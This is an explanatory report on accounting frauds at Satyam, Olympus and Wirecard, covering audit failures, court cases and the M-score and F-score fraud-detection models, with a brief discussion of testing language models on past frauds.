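Price Waterhouse Bangalore and Lovelock & Lewes, two Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network, audited Satyam. Their audit plan called for proper confirmation of the bank balances, but the PCAOB (2011) found that they let Satyam's managers send the requests to the banks and bring back the supposed replies. This gave the client control of steps 3 and 5 of the procedure.

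In its order against five Indian firms in the network, the SEC (2011) found that their staff "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to clients, not only to Satyam, and rarely, if ever, checked the replies with the banks. The firms paid $7.5 million in penalties to the SEC and the PCAOB without admitting or denying the PCAOB's findings. Governance Now's *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India* (2011) quotes the firms as pointing out that neither regulator had found intentional wrongdoing.

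The Quint reported that SEBI found two sets of confirmations for the fixed deposits in the files, and that the auditors had ignored the set the banks sent them directly. Habit explains why the auditors accepted letters from managers, but not why they ignored the banks' own replies.

The auditors had also physically inspected deposit receipts, according to Rediff (2009), but receipts can be forged just as letters can. Some of the forgeries were poor. An investigator, quoted anonymously in a news report that TaxGuru republished, described spelling mistakes, wrong addresses and a misspelled auditor's name. Such errors are easier to notice when the documents are known to be false, but a wrong address on a bank's letter is a good reason to call the bank.

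### A simple lie behind complicated books

An auditor could find out whether Bonlat had €3.95 billion at Bank of America without tracing the bad debts, sham currency contracts and disguised loans that Parmalat's nominees traded with one another across several countries. Tracing those deals might have taken months. Satyam's accounts were simpler than Parmalat's. Vishesh Chandiok, who ran Grant Thornton in India, called cash "the easiest thing to verify" (quoted in Range and Patterson, 2009).

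Outside investors were in a much weaker position. Range and Patterson thought the Satyam fraud would have been difficult or impossible to discover from the company's published accounts, because false cash also removes many of the usual warning signs. Satyam's claimed balances would have made up more than half of its assets, according to a news report republished by TaxGuru. Such a large share is unusual, but a successful software exporter needs few factories and can easily build up cash. Parmalat's combination of reported cash and heavy debt was a stronger reason for suspicion.

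Managers at both companies forged documents to deceive the auditors, but the forgeries worked only because the auditors accepted evidence without proof that it came from the bank. Both cases are mainly failures to act, because an overseer could have learned the truth by asking. The directors had less chance of spotting a forged letter, but they could have asked the auditors whether the largest balances had been confirmed and who had sent the confirmation requests.

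### New rules and old cases

The PCAOB adopted AS 2310 in September 2023 to replace a confirmation standard that was more than 30 years old. The SEC's approval appeared in the Federal Register (2023) that December. For companies whose financial year ends in December, the standard first applied to the audit of 2025. Gadzhieva says auditors must confirm all cash held by third parties, which overlooks the option of checking it directly at the source, such as on a bank's own system. Direct access avoids the risk of a forged letter, but an auditor who follows a link from the client could be looking at a forged website.

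AS 2310 would have made less difference at Satyam than its history suggests. The old standard already required auditors to keep control of any confirmations they used, and the PCAOB penalized Satyam's auditors for breaking that rule. Inspections can detect such lapses only if the audit files are genuine. According to The Progressive Accountant's summary of the SEC's findings, when the audit team learned in 2007 that the PCAOB would inspect its work, it added a back-dated management letter and back-dated requests to confirm customers' debts to its files.

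The cases against the auditors have lasted much longer than the fraud. In April 2015 a court in Hyderabad convicted Raju and nine others, including S. Gopalakrishnan and Srinivas Talluri, the two partners who had signed Satyam's audits. By then the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India had ordered both men permanently removed from its register, along with Satyam's finance chief, its head of internal audit and two other auditors (ICAI, 2015). An appeal panel in the case of those two other auditors found that certifying false accounts for nine years showed "gross disregard" for audit requirements, CAinINDIA reported.

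SEBI acted against the firms as well as the partners. In January 2018 it barred Price Waterhouse firms in India from auditing listed companies for two years. In September 2019 an appeal tribunal quashed the ban, ruling that SEBI had no power to bar auditors, but let SEBI recover 130 million rupees in fees, according to Lokmat Times' *SC restores Sebi's power to restrain erring auditing firms* (2019). That November the Supreme Court suspended the ruling on SEBI's powers and agreed to consider SEBI's appeal.

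In March 2025 an appeal authority reduced Talluri's lifetime removal from the register to ten years. According to ABCAUS's *ICAI Appellate Authority reduces life ban to 10 years*, its reasons were that Talluri had signed the accounts for only a short time, had already spent time in prison, and had been a young professional who would not have doubted the word of Satyam's eminent managers. The last reason is weak, because an auditor's duty is to test what managers say, and the managers of a large company are usually eminent. The authority acknowledged that Talluri had failed to show the skepticism his work required. The ten-year removal took effect on 3 June 2025, according to the official notice reproduced by TaxGuru (2025).

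## Olympus's hidden investment losses and the dismissal of Michael Woodford

Olympus had the money it reported at its banks, unlike Parmalat and Satyam, which had invented theirs. But Olympus had secretly pledged much of that money as collateral for loans to outside funds, which took over its investment losses.

A committee of five lawyers and an accountant, chaired by the former Supreme Court judge Tatsuo Kainaka, explained the scheme in December 2011. The Tokyo District Court drew on the committee's report in a judgment that also examined what Olympus's auditor had known (Courts of Japan, 2024).

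### Losses that new rules would have exposed

From 1985 a sharp rise in the yen cut Olympus's operating profit. Its managers tried to make up the difference by investing in foreign bonds, shares, futures and other financial products. When Japan's asset bubble burst around 1990, these investments lost money. The managers took bigger risks to recover the money but lost more. By about 1998 the losses had reached roughly ¥95 billion.

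Japanese rules generally let companies carry such investments at cost, so Olympus had not reported most of the losses. But Japan was preparing to require mark-to-market accounting, which Enron had used to report profits early, from April 2000. The change would have forced Olympus to report its losses.

Two finance managers, Hideo Yamada and Hisashi Mori, turned to *tobashi*, Japanese for making losses "fly away" by selling a bad investment at its original cost. By March 1998, the financiers Akio Nakagawa and Hajime Sagawa had set up two Cayman Islands funds at the managers' request to act as buyers, according to Olympus' *略称・用語一覧*, the glossary of a later report on the directors' liability.

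The funds had no money of their own. In a simplified version of the scheme, a company has ¥10 billion in cash and a bond that cost ¥10 billion but is now worth ¥4 billion:

| Step | What the accounts show (¥ billions) | True value (¥ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | Cash 10, bond 10 | 14 |
| The company deposits its cash at a bank and pledges it, and the bank lends 10 to a fund | Deposit 10, bond 10 | 14 |
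| The fund buys the bond for 10 | Deposit 10, cash 10 | 14 |
| Years later, the company pays the fund 6 for a worthless business, and the fund sells the bond and repays the bank | Deposit 10, cash 4, goodwill 6 | 14 |
| The company writes off the goodwill | Deposit 10, cash 4 | 14 |

Goodwill is the amount by which the price paid for a company exceeds the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. When the buyer finally reports its ¥6 billion loss, the loss looks like the result of a bad acquisition.

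Olympus supplied the funds with money in several ways:

| Route | What Olympus provided | What the funds received |
|---|---|---|
| Liechtenstein, loans | Japanese government bonds and other assets pledged to LGT Bank | About ¥30 billion |
| Liechtenstein, investment | About ¥35 billion placed in a fund run by LGT's group | ¥19.4 billion, through two other entities |
| Singapore | Deposits pledged to Commerzbank and later to Société Générale | Part of the banks' loans to two shell entities, which reached ¥45.6 billion at Commerzbank |
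| Japan | ¥30 billion placed in a venture-capital fund | About ¥30 billion at times |

Some of this money replaced earlier loans, so the amounts cannot simply be added together. One of the Cayman funds would return the money before the venture fund's year-end, so that the auditor saw an ordinary bank deposit, and then take it back. The regulator's diagram of the scheme marks entities that Olympus should have consolidated (Financial Services Agency, 2012).

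### Overpaying to fill the gap

Between 2003 and 2005, funds in the scheme bought shares in three small Japanese companies. In 2006 they traded some of the shares among themselves at far higher prices, and in 2008 Olympus bought shares at even higher prices.

| Company | Business | Funds' first price per share | March 2006 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altis | Recycling medical waste | ¥50,000 | ¥5.8 million | ¥11 million |
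| Humalabo | Foods made with shiitake extract | ¥50,000 | ¥14.4 million | ¥20.5 million |
| News Chef | Microwave cookware | ¥200,000 | ¥4.5 million | ¥9.5 million |

Humalabo's share price had risen 410-fold in less than three years. Papers for a board meeting in February 2008 supported the purchases with a forecast that Altis's annual sales would grow from ¥0.6 billion to ¥19.4 billion in four years. The board approved the purchases and let the president, Tsuyoshi Kikukawa, set the prices within wide ranges. Olympus spent ¥73.4 billion on the three companies and wrote off ¥55.7 billion of it within a year of the last purchase.

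The second source of money was Olympus's takeover of Gyrus, a British maker of medical devices, for about $2 billion. Sagawa's firm, Axes, advised Olympus on the deal. The contract appeared to limit the fee to 5% of the price, but Axes took most of the fee in rights to shares, whose value could exceed that limit.

Olympus paid Axes $17 million in cash. In September 2008 Olympus paid $50 million to cancel some of the rights and exchanged others, worth $177 million, for preference shares that entitled their holder to 85% of Gyrus's after-tax profit. In March 2010 it bought back the preference shares for $620 million. The three payments totaled $687 million, about a third of what Olympus had paid for Gyrus itself.

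Axes had sold its rights for $24 million to Axam, a Cayman Islands company that Sagawa had also founded. Axam then sold them to Olympus for $670 million, and most of that money went to eliminate the hidden losses. The funds had taken on ¥117.7 billion of losses, and the cost of running the scheme brought the total to ¥134.8 billion, or about $1.7 billion at the time, according to Olympus's notice of the committee's findings, *第三者委員会の調査報告書の受領に関するお知らせ* (2011). Unlike Andrew Fastow at Enron, nobody at Olympus had pocketed the money, Kainaka said in Tech Wire Asia's *Probe finds elaborate cover-up at ‘rotten’ Olympus*.

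### Woodford's questions

Michael Woodford, a British executive, became president of Olympus in April 2011, and Kikukawa moved up to chairman. Three months later, the Japanese magazine FACTA published allegations about the company, according to *Der Olympus-Skandal* (2014), a University of St. Gallen teaching case.

On 23 September Woodford wrote to Mori, by then a senior director, about the Gyrus fees and the three small companies, and asked why Olympus had changed auditors in 2009. He then hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to examine the Gyrus payments. On 11 October he sent PwC's 30-page report to Kikukawa with his sixth letter, *Serious Governance Concerns Relating to the Company’s M&A Activities* (2011).

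PwC advised that the normal fee for such a deal was about 1% of the price and at most 2%, or $20 million to $40 million. Woodford found no evidence that Olympus had investigated Axes or Axam before paying them. The Cayman authorities had struck Axam off their register three months after the last payment for not paying its license fees. Olympus still could not say who owned it. KPMG had refused to give an opinion on Gyrus's accounts for the year to March 2009, stating that "proper accounting records have not been maintained."

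Woodford's letter did not mention the old investment losses. He attributed the payments to "calamitous errors and exceptionally poor judgement", and he had enough evidence to show that the payments made no commercial sense. He asked Kikukawa and Mori to resign and proposed meeting them on Friday, 14 October, but the board dismissed him that day.

### The admission and the court cases

Woodford went public. By 3 November he had met British and American authorities but had heard nothing from Japanese ones, and he did not meet Japanese prosecutors until 24 November, according to GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan’s governance*. Shareholders demanded an explanation, and Olympus appointed Kainaka's committee on 1 November. Olympus then admitted using the inflated payments to cover losses. Its shares fell as low as ¥424, although Olympus' *Annual Report 2013* (2013) shows that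 they had regained their earlier level by May 2013.

Kikukawa, Mori and Yamada left Olympus on 24 November 2011. In July 2013 a Tokyo court gave them suspended prison sentences of two and a half to three years and fined Olympus ¥700 million. In 2017 the Tokyo District Court ordered former executives, including Kikukawa, to pay the company about ¥59 billion in damages.

### What the auditors saw

On 30 September 1999, Olympus's auditor, a firm later called KPMG AZSA, learned from an insider that the company was practicing tobashi. Its staff went to Olympus that day and questioned Yamada and Mori. They discovered that Olympus had sold a foreign bond to a fund just before the half-year accounts. They made the company cancel the sale at once, close the investment accounts involved, and report a loss of about ¥17 billion.

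The auditors looked for other investments that Olympus had sold before an accounting date and bought back afterwards, the usual form of tobashi. They found none because the Cayman funds kept what they bought. The legal scholar 飯田 (2012) notes in *オリンパス事件・大王製紙事件について* that Olympus may also have misled the auditors about market prices.

The auditors asked Olympus's banks to confirm its balances every year. LGT and Société Générale replied with their own letters, which gave the correct amounts but did not mention that Olympus had pledged the assets. In some years the auditors' forms asked about pledged deposits, but not about pledged securities. In March 2002 the parent company held about three-quarters of its cash and securities at these two banks. A second request might have exposed the scheme, but a Société Générale employee in Singapore was helping Yamada and Mori, so the auditors might not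 have received an honest answer.

By December 2008 the outside auditors doubted the value of the three companies and the size of the Gyrus fee. In March 2009 they warned Kikukawa that the companies' shares might be worth nothing. He asked for more time, saying the businesses could still become a great success. In April the outside auditors took their doubts to Olympus's corporate auditors, officers who monitor a Japanese company's directors but do not vote with them. The outside auditors also threatened to invoke a law on reporting suspected violations if Olympus published its results without their agreement.

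Under pressure from its auditors, Olympus wrote down the three companies, charged ¥15.5 billion of the Gyrus fee as a loss, and canceled its first plan to buy back Axam's preference shares. The auditors also insisted on an outside inquiry. A panel of three experts began work on 11 May 2009 and reported six days later that it had found no wrongdoing, but warned that it had not verified the facts it was given and had interviewed very few people. The auditors' lawyer advised that refusing an opinion despite this report could expose their firm to a lawsuit. The auditors approved the accounts on 20 May, and the next day Kikukawa told them that Olympus would not reappoint their firm.

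The incoming auditor, Ernst & Young ShinNihon, asked the outgoing auditors whether they doubted the managers' integrity. They mentioned unusual transactions and an earlier disagreement but said they had no doubts. They did not show ShinNihon the working papers that explained their judgments. The following March, Olympus's board approved the $620 million payment to Axam.

Kainaka's committee criticized KPMG AZSA for approving the accounts "without in-depth evaluation" amid a serious dispute, as quoted in City A.M.'s *Snapshot of a Scandal*. But in December 2024 the Tokyo District Court rejected a claim by shareholders that the firm should pay Olympus ¥212.8 billion. The judges found the audit work adequate because nothing had pointed specifically to false accounts, and they thought the scheme too ingenious for an auditor to suspect.

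This reasoning is persuasive about the route the money took through 13 funds and other entities in several countries, but less so about the purchases themselves. In April 2008, Mori and his colleagues told the auditors that they did not know who had invested in the two funds that had just sold Olympus ¥47 billion of shares. Even without suspecting tobashi, an auditor could have insisted on an answer before signing. The judges, however, were deciding only whether the firm had broken a legal duty.

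### Why the directors voted together

The board had 15 members in October 2011, including Woodford. Of these, the investigators of the directors' liability classed only Kikukawa, Mori and Makoto Nakatsuka among those who knew or could have known of the scheme. The other 11, not counting Woodford, were not protecting that secret, and he had copied nine of them on his letter.

Kainaka's committee blamed Olympus's culture, calling the management "rotten to the core" and criticizing the "group mentality of the typical salarymen", as quoted in Foreign Policy Association's *3rd party panel calls Olympus management rotten*. It also found that anyone who objected had to be ready to lose their job. That risk was real for executives who had spent their careers at the company and depended on Kikukawa for promotion.

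Many writers extended this criticism to Japanese boards in general. In *Remarks by Shozaburo Jimi, Minister of State for Financial Services* (2011), Jimi objected to judging every listed company by Olympus. He had an interest in defending the market, but the evidence partly supports him. A company insider reported the tobashi in 1999, a Japanese magazine published the first allegations, and a Japanese audit firm challenged Kikukawa. Enron's directors, most of them American outsiders, hardly ever voted against a proposal either.

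The directors may have had a more specific reason not to support Woodford. Nine of the 11 had been on the board when it approved the $620 million payment, so supporting him would have meant admitting that they had approved a fee they could not explain. The other two were outside directors who had joined only in June 2011. Some directors may also have underestimated how many colleagues shared their doubts, as directors of American companies often do. The corporate auditors were not an independent check, because Yamada had become one of them that June.

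### New rules for boards and auditors

In 2012 Olympus separated supervising managers from running the business, gave outside directors a larger role and expanded its internal complaints system. Japanese companies hit by scandal now customarily appoint an independent committee like Kainaka's, according to ECGI's *Japan’s corporate scandals reconsidered*.

A Japanese auditing standard adopted in 2013 required auditors to respond more firmly to signs of fraud and to discuss them with any firm that replaces them. The latter requirement addressed the poor handover between Olympus's auditors. The Corporate Governance Code of 2015 required listed companies to appoint at least two independent directors or explain why they had not. Directors' independence matters more than their number, since Olympus already had three outside directors when it dismissed Woodford.

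## Detecting manipulation from published accounts: the M-score, the F-score and their successors

Outside investors cannot read a company's contracts or write to its bank, but they can compare the figures it publishes. This can expose manipulation because every entry in the accounts has a counterpart. If managers invent a sale, they must also record what the company received for it, usually a debt owed by the customer, so customers' debts grow faster than sales. If they hide a cost, they must record the money spent as an asset, such as equipment or unsold goods.

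Harrington's *Formulas for detection* (2005) gives the example of Comptronix, a young American technology company. Its sales rose 66% between 1989 and 1990, while customers' unpaid bills rose 155% and its inventory 175%. In 1992 its directors discovered that three officers had been overstating its earnings.

An honest company can produce similar figures by giving customers longer to pay or stocking up for a new product. Researchers therefore combine several ratios in one formula, with weights chosen to best separate known manipulators from other companies.

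### Beneish's eight ratios

Messod Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, published the best-known formula, the M-score, in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). He used SEC enforcement actions and news reports to find 74 companies that had manipulated their earnings between 1982 and 1992, and compared them with 2,332 others from the same industries and years. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, reproduces the result:

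M = −4.84 + 4.679 TATA + 0.920 DSRI + 0.892 SGI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.327 LVGI − 0.172 SGAI

| Ratio | Calculation | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| DSRI, days' sales in receivables | Unpaid bills ÷ sales, this year relative to last | Sales may be false or early |
| GMI, gross margin | Last year's gross margin ÷ this year's | A worsening business gives managers a motive |
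| AQI, asset quality | Share of assets other than current assets, property and equipment, this year relative to last | Managers may have recorded costs as assets |
| SGI, sales growth | This year's sales ÷ last year's | Investors expect fast growth to continue |
| DEPI, depreciation | Last year's depreciation rate ÷ this year's | Slower depreciation raises profit |
| SGAI, selling and administrative expenses | Expenses ÷ sales, this year relative to last | If sales outrun expenses, some may be false |
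| TATA, total accruals | Accruals ÷ total assets, this year only | Profit has not arrived as cash |
| LVGI, leverage | Debt ÷ assets, this year relative to last | Lenders' limits may give a motive, though the estimated weight is negative |

Some of these ratios measure distortions that manipulation leaves in the accounts. Others, such as growth and falling margins, measure pressure on managers to manipulate, which many of them resist.

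A higher score means a higher estimated probability of manipulation. Beneish proposed three cut-offs, depending on how much worse it is to miss a manipulator than to accuse an honest company: −1.49 if a miss is 10 times as bad, −1.78 if it is 20 times as bad, and −1.89 if it is 40 times as bad. The model assumes a normal distribution, under which these scores correspond to probabilities of about 7%, 4% and 3%. A company can therefore exceed the cut-off even though it is probably honest according to the model.

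The M-score correctly classified 76% of the manipulators and 82.5% of the other companies in the data that Beneish used to estimate its weights. Among the companies he held back for testing, the figures were 56.1% and 90.9%, according to *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* (2023).

### One company, three sets of accounts

Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 million in each of two years. Each year the goods it sells cost 600 million and its selling and administrative expenses are 200 million. At the end of the first year, customers owe it 150 million. Its total assets are 1,000 million, including 400 million of property and equipment and 200 million of other long-term assets. Its debts are 500 million. It charges 40 million of depreciation a year, spends the same amount on new equipment, and pays out its profit, so its balance sheet does not change.

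Now suppose the managers add 200 million of false sales in the second year. They can pretend that customers still owe the money or that customers have paid. Ignoring tax, the M-score under each version is:

| | Honest accounts | False sales, shown as unpaid | False sales, shown as cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI | 1.00 | 1.94 | 0.83 |
| GMI | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AQI | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SGI | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
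| DEPI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SGAI | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| TATA | −0.040 | 0.133 | −0.033 |
| LVGI | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| M-score | −2.67 | −0.90 | −2.70 |

The unpaid bills from false sales push the score far above every cut-off. But if the managers also forge a bank balance, the company looks slightly less suspicious than it would have with honest accounts. The false cash removes the unpaid bills and the accruals, and the false sales improve the company's margins and reduce its debt relative to its assets.

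### The Cornell students' report on Enron

In the spring of 1998, six business students at Cornell University spent about six weeks studying Enron for a class taught by Charles Lee. Their 23-page report noted that Enron "may be manipulating its earnings" and recommended selling the shares, then at $48. The business school posted the report publicly on its website. Malcolm Gladwell ended his article on Enron with this story, presenting it as evidence that careful readers could have seen through the company. Bayesian Heresy's *Malcolm Gladwell on Enron* (2007) quotes the passage.

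Joe Nocera, quoted in *Enron and the curse of contrarianism* (Monck, 2007), looked up the students' report and found a less impressive story. The students recommended selling mainly because they saw little chance of a near-term rise. They were neutral on the shares in the long term and set a target price of $42, which does not suggest that they suspected fraud. They had calculated an M-score above their cut-off, but after looking into the reasons they found "no cause for concern".

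Harrington gives several of the ratios they calculated from Enron's 1997 accounts. The last column below compares each with a company that had unchanged ratios and no accruals, which would score −2.48.

| | Enron, 1997 | Average manipulator | Effect on Enron's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 1.526 | 1.607 | +0.47 |
| Gross margin | 1.448 | 1.193 | +0.24 |
| Asset quality | 1.308 | 1.254 | +0.12 |
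| Selling and administrative expenses | 0.649 | 1.041 | +0.06 |
| Unpaid bills | 0.625 | 1.465 | −0.35 |
| Debt, depreciation and accruals together | | | +0.05 |
| M-score | | | −1.89 |

Sales growth raised the score most, and the students reasonably attributed that growth to Enron's purchase of the utility Portland General Electric. Without any sales growth, the score would have been −2.36, below the students' cut-off of −2.22. They also considered the falling margins and the growth in less certain assets, but found nothing wrong. Enron's restatement later removed most of its 1997 profit, partly because of Chewco, but nothing in the published ratios had pointed to that entity.

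The result also depends on the cut-off. According to Harrington, −2.22 was the standard for a five-ratio version of the model, but the students had used all eight ratios. Enron's score was below Beneish's cut-offs of −1.49 and −1.78 and equal to his lowest cut-off. The M-score therefore identified Enron in 1998 only for users willing to investigate a great many companies.

Beneish, who consulted for Arthur Andersen, has said that his model detected Enron before it collapsed. But Andersen had already placed Enron in its highest risk category, so another warning might have made little difference.

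### The F-score

In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011), Dechow, Ge and colleagues wanted a score that was easy to interpret for any single company. They read 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of quarterly or annual accounts. For their basic model, they had enough data on 494 annual accounts that overstated earnings and 132,967 others.

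The basic model has seven variables. The authors showed how to calculate the score for Enron in 2000, and their averages for all companies reveal what made Enron unusual:

| Variable | Weight | Average company | Enron, 2000 | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals, broadly defined | 0.790 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.00 |
| Change in unpaid bills | 2.518 | 0.014 | 0.176 | +0.41 |
| Change in inventory | 1.191 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.00 |
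| "Soft" assets (all except cash, property and equipment) | 1.979 | 0.518 | 0.800 | +0.56 |
| Growth in cash sales | 0.171 | 0.210 | 1.333 | +0.19 |
| Change in return on assets | −0.932 | −0.010 | −0.013 | 0.00 |
| Issued shares or debt (1 if yes) | 1.029 | 0.825 | 1 | +0.18 |

Multiplying Enron's figures by the weights and adding the constant, −7.893, gives a predicted value of −4.575. The model converts a predicted value x into a probability with the formula eˣ / (1 + eˣ), which gives 1.02% for Enron. Of all the accounts studied, 0.37% were misstated, and dividing 1.02% by 0.37% gives an F-score of 2.76. By the model's estimate, Enron was nearly three times as likely as a randomly chosen company to have misstated its accounts. A score above 1 indicates "above normal risk" and one above 2.45 indicates "high risk".

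Enron's accruals were slightly below average in that calculation, probably because the money from prepays and customers' deposits came with matching liabilities, which reduce the measure. A test of accruals alone would have missed Enron. The full score is still weaker evidence than it seems that Enron could have been caught in advance, because the authors calculated it a decade later and probably included Enron in the sample they used to estimate the weights.

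The F-score ranked companies fairly well. The highest-scoring fifth of accounts contained 51% of the known misstatements, and the lowest-scoring fifth contained 3%. Adding data on employees and leases, and then on share prices, hardly improved the ranking.

Average F-scores were already about 1.5 in the three years before a misstatement, rose to 1.9 during it and then fell to about 1.0. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers first use up the flexibility the rules allow and then break them. If so, some companies the score wrongly flags are using that flexibility without breaking the rules.

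### Why most suspects are honest

A test that catches most frauds can still point mainly at honest companies, because there are so many more of them. If p is the share of companies that cheat, s the share of cheats the test catches and f the share of honest companies it wrongly flags, then:

Share of flagged companies that cheat = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, illustrates the problem with 10,000 listed companies, of which 60 are frauds. Applying the published error rates to the same 10,000 companies gives:

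| Test | Frauds caught, of 60 | Honest companies flagged, of 9,940 | Companies flagged per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-score, at its holdout rates | 34 | 905 | 28 |
| F-score above 2.45 | 11 | 498 | 45 |
| F-score above 1.00 | 41 | 3,609 | 89 |
| Newer models, in the school's example | 42 | 3,976 | 96 |

The M-score looks best here partly because its error rates come from a small, matched sample. Even so, fewer than 4% of the companies it flags are frauds.

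The base rate of 60 frauds in 10,000 may be too low, since many frauds probably go undetected. If 6% of companies cheated, 28% of those the M-score flags would be guilty. Researchers cannot easily tell which rate is closer to the truth, because they count uncaught manipulators as honest. Dechow and colleagues point out that the SEC has a limited budget and tends to pursue cases with strong evidence.

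### Who can afford a false alarm

Dechow and colleagues explain how to choose an F-score cut-off, assuming each investigation costs $1 and always finds any misstatement. In their data, investigating every company with a score above 1.00 would cost $48,621 and find 339 misstatements, or $143 for each. This is worthwhile if each missed misstatement costs more than $143. If a miss costs less than $50, it is cheaper not to investigate any company.

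In *The Costs of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Patrick Vorst compared seven models more fully. They found that newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as the M-score but wrongly flagged far more companies, according to the Kelley School of Business. They concluded that the M-score remained the most economical choice for investors. Beneish was judging his own model, but the arithmetic above supports the concern about false alarms. He also recalled that accounting firms' lawyers had resisted such models because they feared lawsuits over wrongly flagged companies.

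Feng, Shan and Taylor (2017), in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, think researchers worry too much about false alarms. A false alarm leads an auditor to do some extra work, but missing a large overstatement may lead to a lawsuit. They criticize models of "unexpected accruals", which estimate the accruals a company should normally have and treat the rest as suspicious. One such model detected an overstatement equal to 2% of a company's assets only 26.8% of the time. Since companies typically earn about 4% of their assets, the model would probably miss an overstatement that inflated a typical profit by half.

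Their own score combines accruals with simple warning signs, such as changes in sales, inventory and reserves for bad debts. It missed about 25% of overstatements, compared with more than 75% for the unexpected-accruals models. But Feng and colleagues assumed that 1% to 4% of companies commit fraud, well above the 0.37% in Dechow's data, which understates the burden of false alarms.

The disagreement is largely about what happens after a company is flagged. Fully investigating 28 companies to find one fraud would be expensive and would anger the other 27 clients. Telephoning a bank or examining a few more contracts costs little, and an auditor has to do some of this work anyway.

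Investors can respond to a high M-score even more easily, by not buying the shares. In *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (2013), Beneish, Lee and Nichols found that shares in companies with high M-scores earned lower returns, even when compared with those of companies of similar size, valuation or accruals. The effect was strongest among companies with low accruals, whose earnings would normally look reliable. An investor can therefore benefit from avoiding high-scoring companies without knowing which of them are frauds. Charles Lee, who co-wrote the paper, had taught the Cornell students.

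### Tests on other companies

Later tests of the two scores have produced very different results, many of which the South African study summarizes. Beneish and two colleagues reported in 2013 that the M-score identified 71% of manipulators in American data from 1993 to 2010. Beneish and Vorst later found a rate of 23.18% in data from 1979 to 2016, and a Chinese study found 29.63%. In another American test, the M-score did no better than chance, flagging 54.2% of fraudulent accounts and 54.5% of the others. The F-score did much better in that test, catching 70.0% of frauds and clearing 84.9% of the rest, although on a smaller sample.

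The South African researchers tested both scores on 23 manipulated sets of accounts and 2,320 others from 2006 to 2018. Both missed most of the manipulated accounts, and most of the accounts they flagged had not been manipulated. The researchers then estimated new weights from South African data. This raised the F-score's detection rate by 58.7 percentage points on average, but its false positive rate rose by 48.1 points. The M-score produced slightly fewer false positives but also caught slightly fewer manipulated accounts. With only 23 cases, one or two companies can change such results noticeably.

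The wrongly flagged South African companies showed at least as much evidence of managed earnings as the manipulators. *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* offers two explanations: the scores may not suit the country, or its regulators may have missed some manipulators. The data cannot show which is correct, and both may be.

Economic conditions can also raise M-scores. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* reports that 8,486 of 25,468 companies, or 33%, exceeded a cut-off of −2.2 in 2011 and 2012. Greece was then in a deep recession, when honest companies' margins were falling and their customers were paying late. Flagging a third of companies would not help an inspector much in deciding which to investigate.

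### Machine learning and language models

A machine-learning model can find combinations of figures that a researcher would not think to put in a formula. Neural networks are now the most common method in academic work on fraud detection, but it is hard to explain why they flag a particular company, and an auditor needs that explanation to know what to check. The South African study also cites research by Walker, who found that advanced methods did not necessarily predict better than the F-score or even a simple screen for sales growth.

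Part of the dispute is about how to measure success. Researchers often use the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent company gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The F-score's distribution across the five groups implies about 0.71, but at a cut-off of 1.00 it flags 143 sets of accounts for every misstatement it catches. Beneish considers such measures misleading because frauds are rare and missing one has a different cost from wrongly flagging an honest company.

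A careless test can also make a model look better than it is. A company that misstates its accounts for five years contributes five similar records. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the model may identify the company rather than detect fraud. Enforcement also takes years, so a fair test of what a model could have predicted in 2000 must exclude from the training data every case that the SEC announced later.

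Large language models can read the footnotes that ratio formulas leave out, including the one in which Enron described its dealings with LJM. But they are hard to test on past frauds, because their training data contain many descriptions of Enron's collapse. Researchers can remove the company's name, but a figure such as Enron's $100.8 billion of revenue may still identify it. A convincing test would use accounts published after a model's training ended, and researchers would then have to wait years to learn which were false.

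### Invented cash and managers who know the test

Parmalat and Satyam resembled the third version of the invented company's accounts because they reported false bank balances in place of the unpaid bills that these formulas measure. Their actual scores would also have depended on their growth, margins and debt, so false cash does not guarantee a low score. The M-score flagged the Chinese drug company Kangmei Pharmaceutical in 2017, according to the Kelley School of Business, even though Kangmei had invented cash as well as revenue.

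Olympus posed a different problem for the formulas because its sales were real and its hidden losses were old. Most M-score ratios compare one year with the next, so they cannot reveal a loss that is missing from both years. The goodwill from Olympus's overpriced acquisitions in 2008 would have raised its asset-quality ratio, but goodwill from an honest acquisition would have raised it too.

Managers can look up the M-score as easily as investors can. A company with too many unpaid customer bills can sell them to a separate entity before the end of the year, as the pump maker did, and improve both its unpaid-bills ratio and its accruals. Such adaptation might explain why the M-score did worse in some later tests, but so might changes in business, different cut-offs and different kinds of cases. The 71% success rate reported in 2013, 14 years after the formula appeared, suggests that many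 manipulators had not adapted. Parmalat was inventing assets before Beneish published his article, so it had other reasons for doing so.

Adapting also carries a risk, because an auditor can check false cash with a bank more easily than a customer's promise to pay.

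## Wirecard's fictitious payment business and the cash it was said to have earned

Wirecard handled card payments for online merchants from Aschheim, near Munich. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Part of its business was real, but German prosecutors say it also reported invented sales worth billions of euros over several years, mostly through three firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Unlike Parmalat and Satyam, which had claimed to hold their false cash in company bank accounts, Wirecard said a trustee held much of its cash. This put one more outsider between the auditor and the bank.

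### How a card payment works

When a shopper pays an online store €100 by card, the store relies on an acquirer, a bank or payment company that accepts card payments for merchants. The acquirer sends the payment request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. That bank pays, and the store receives perhaps €98. The issuing bank, the network and the acquirer share the other €2.

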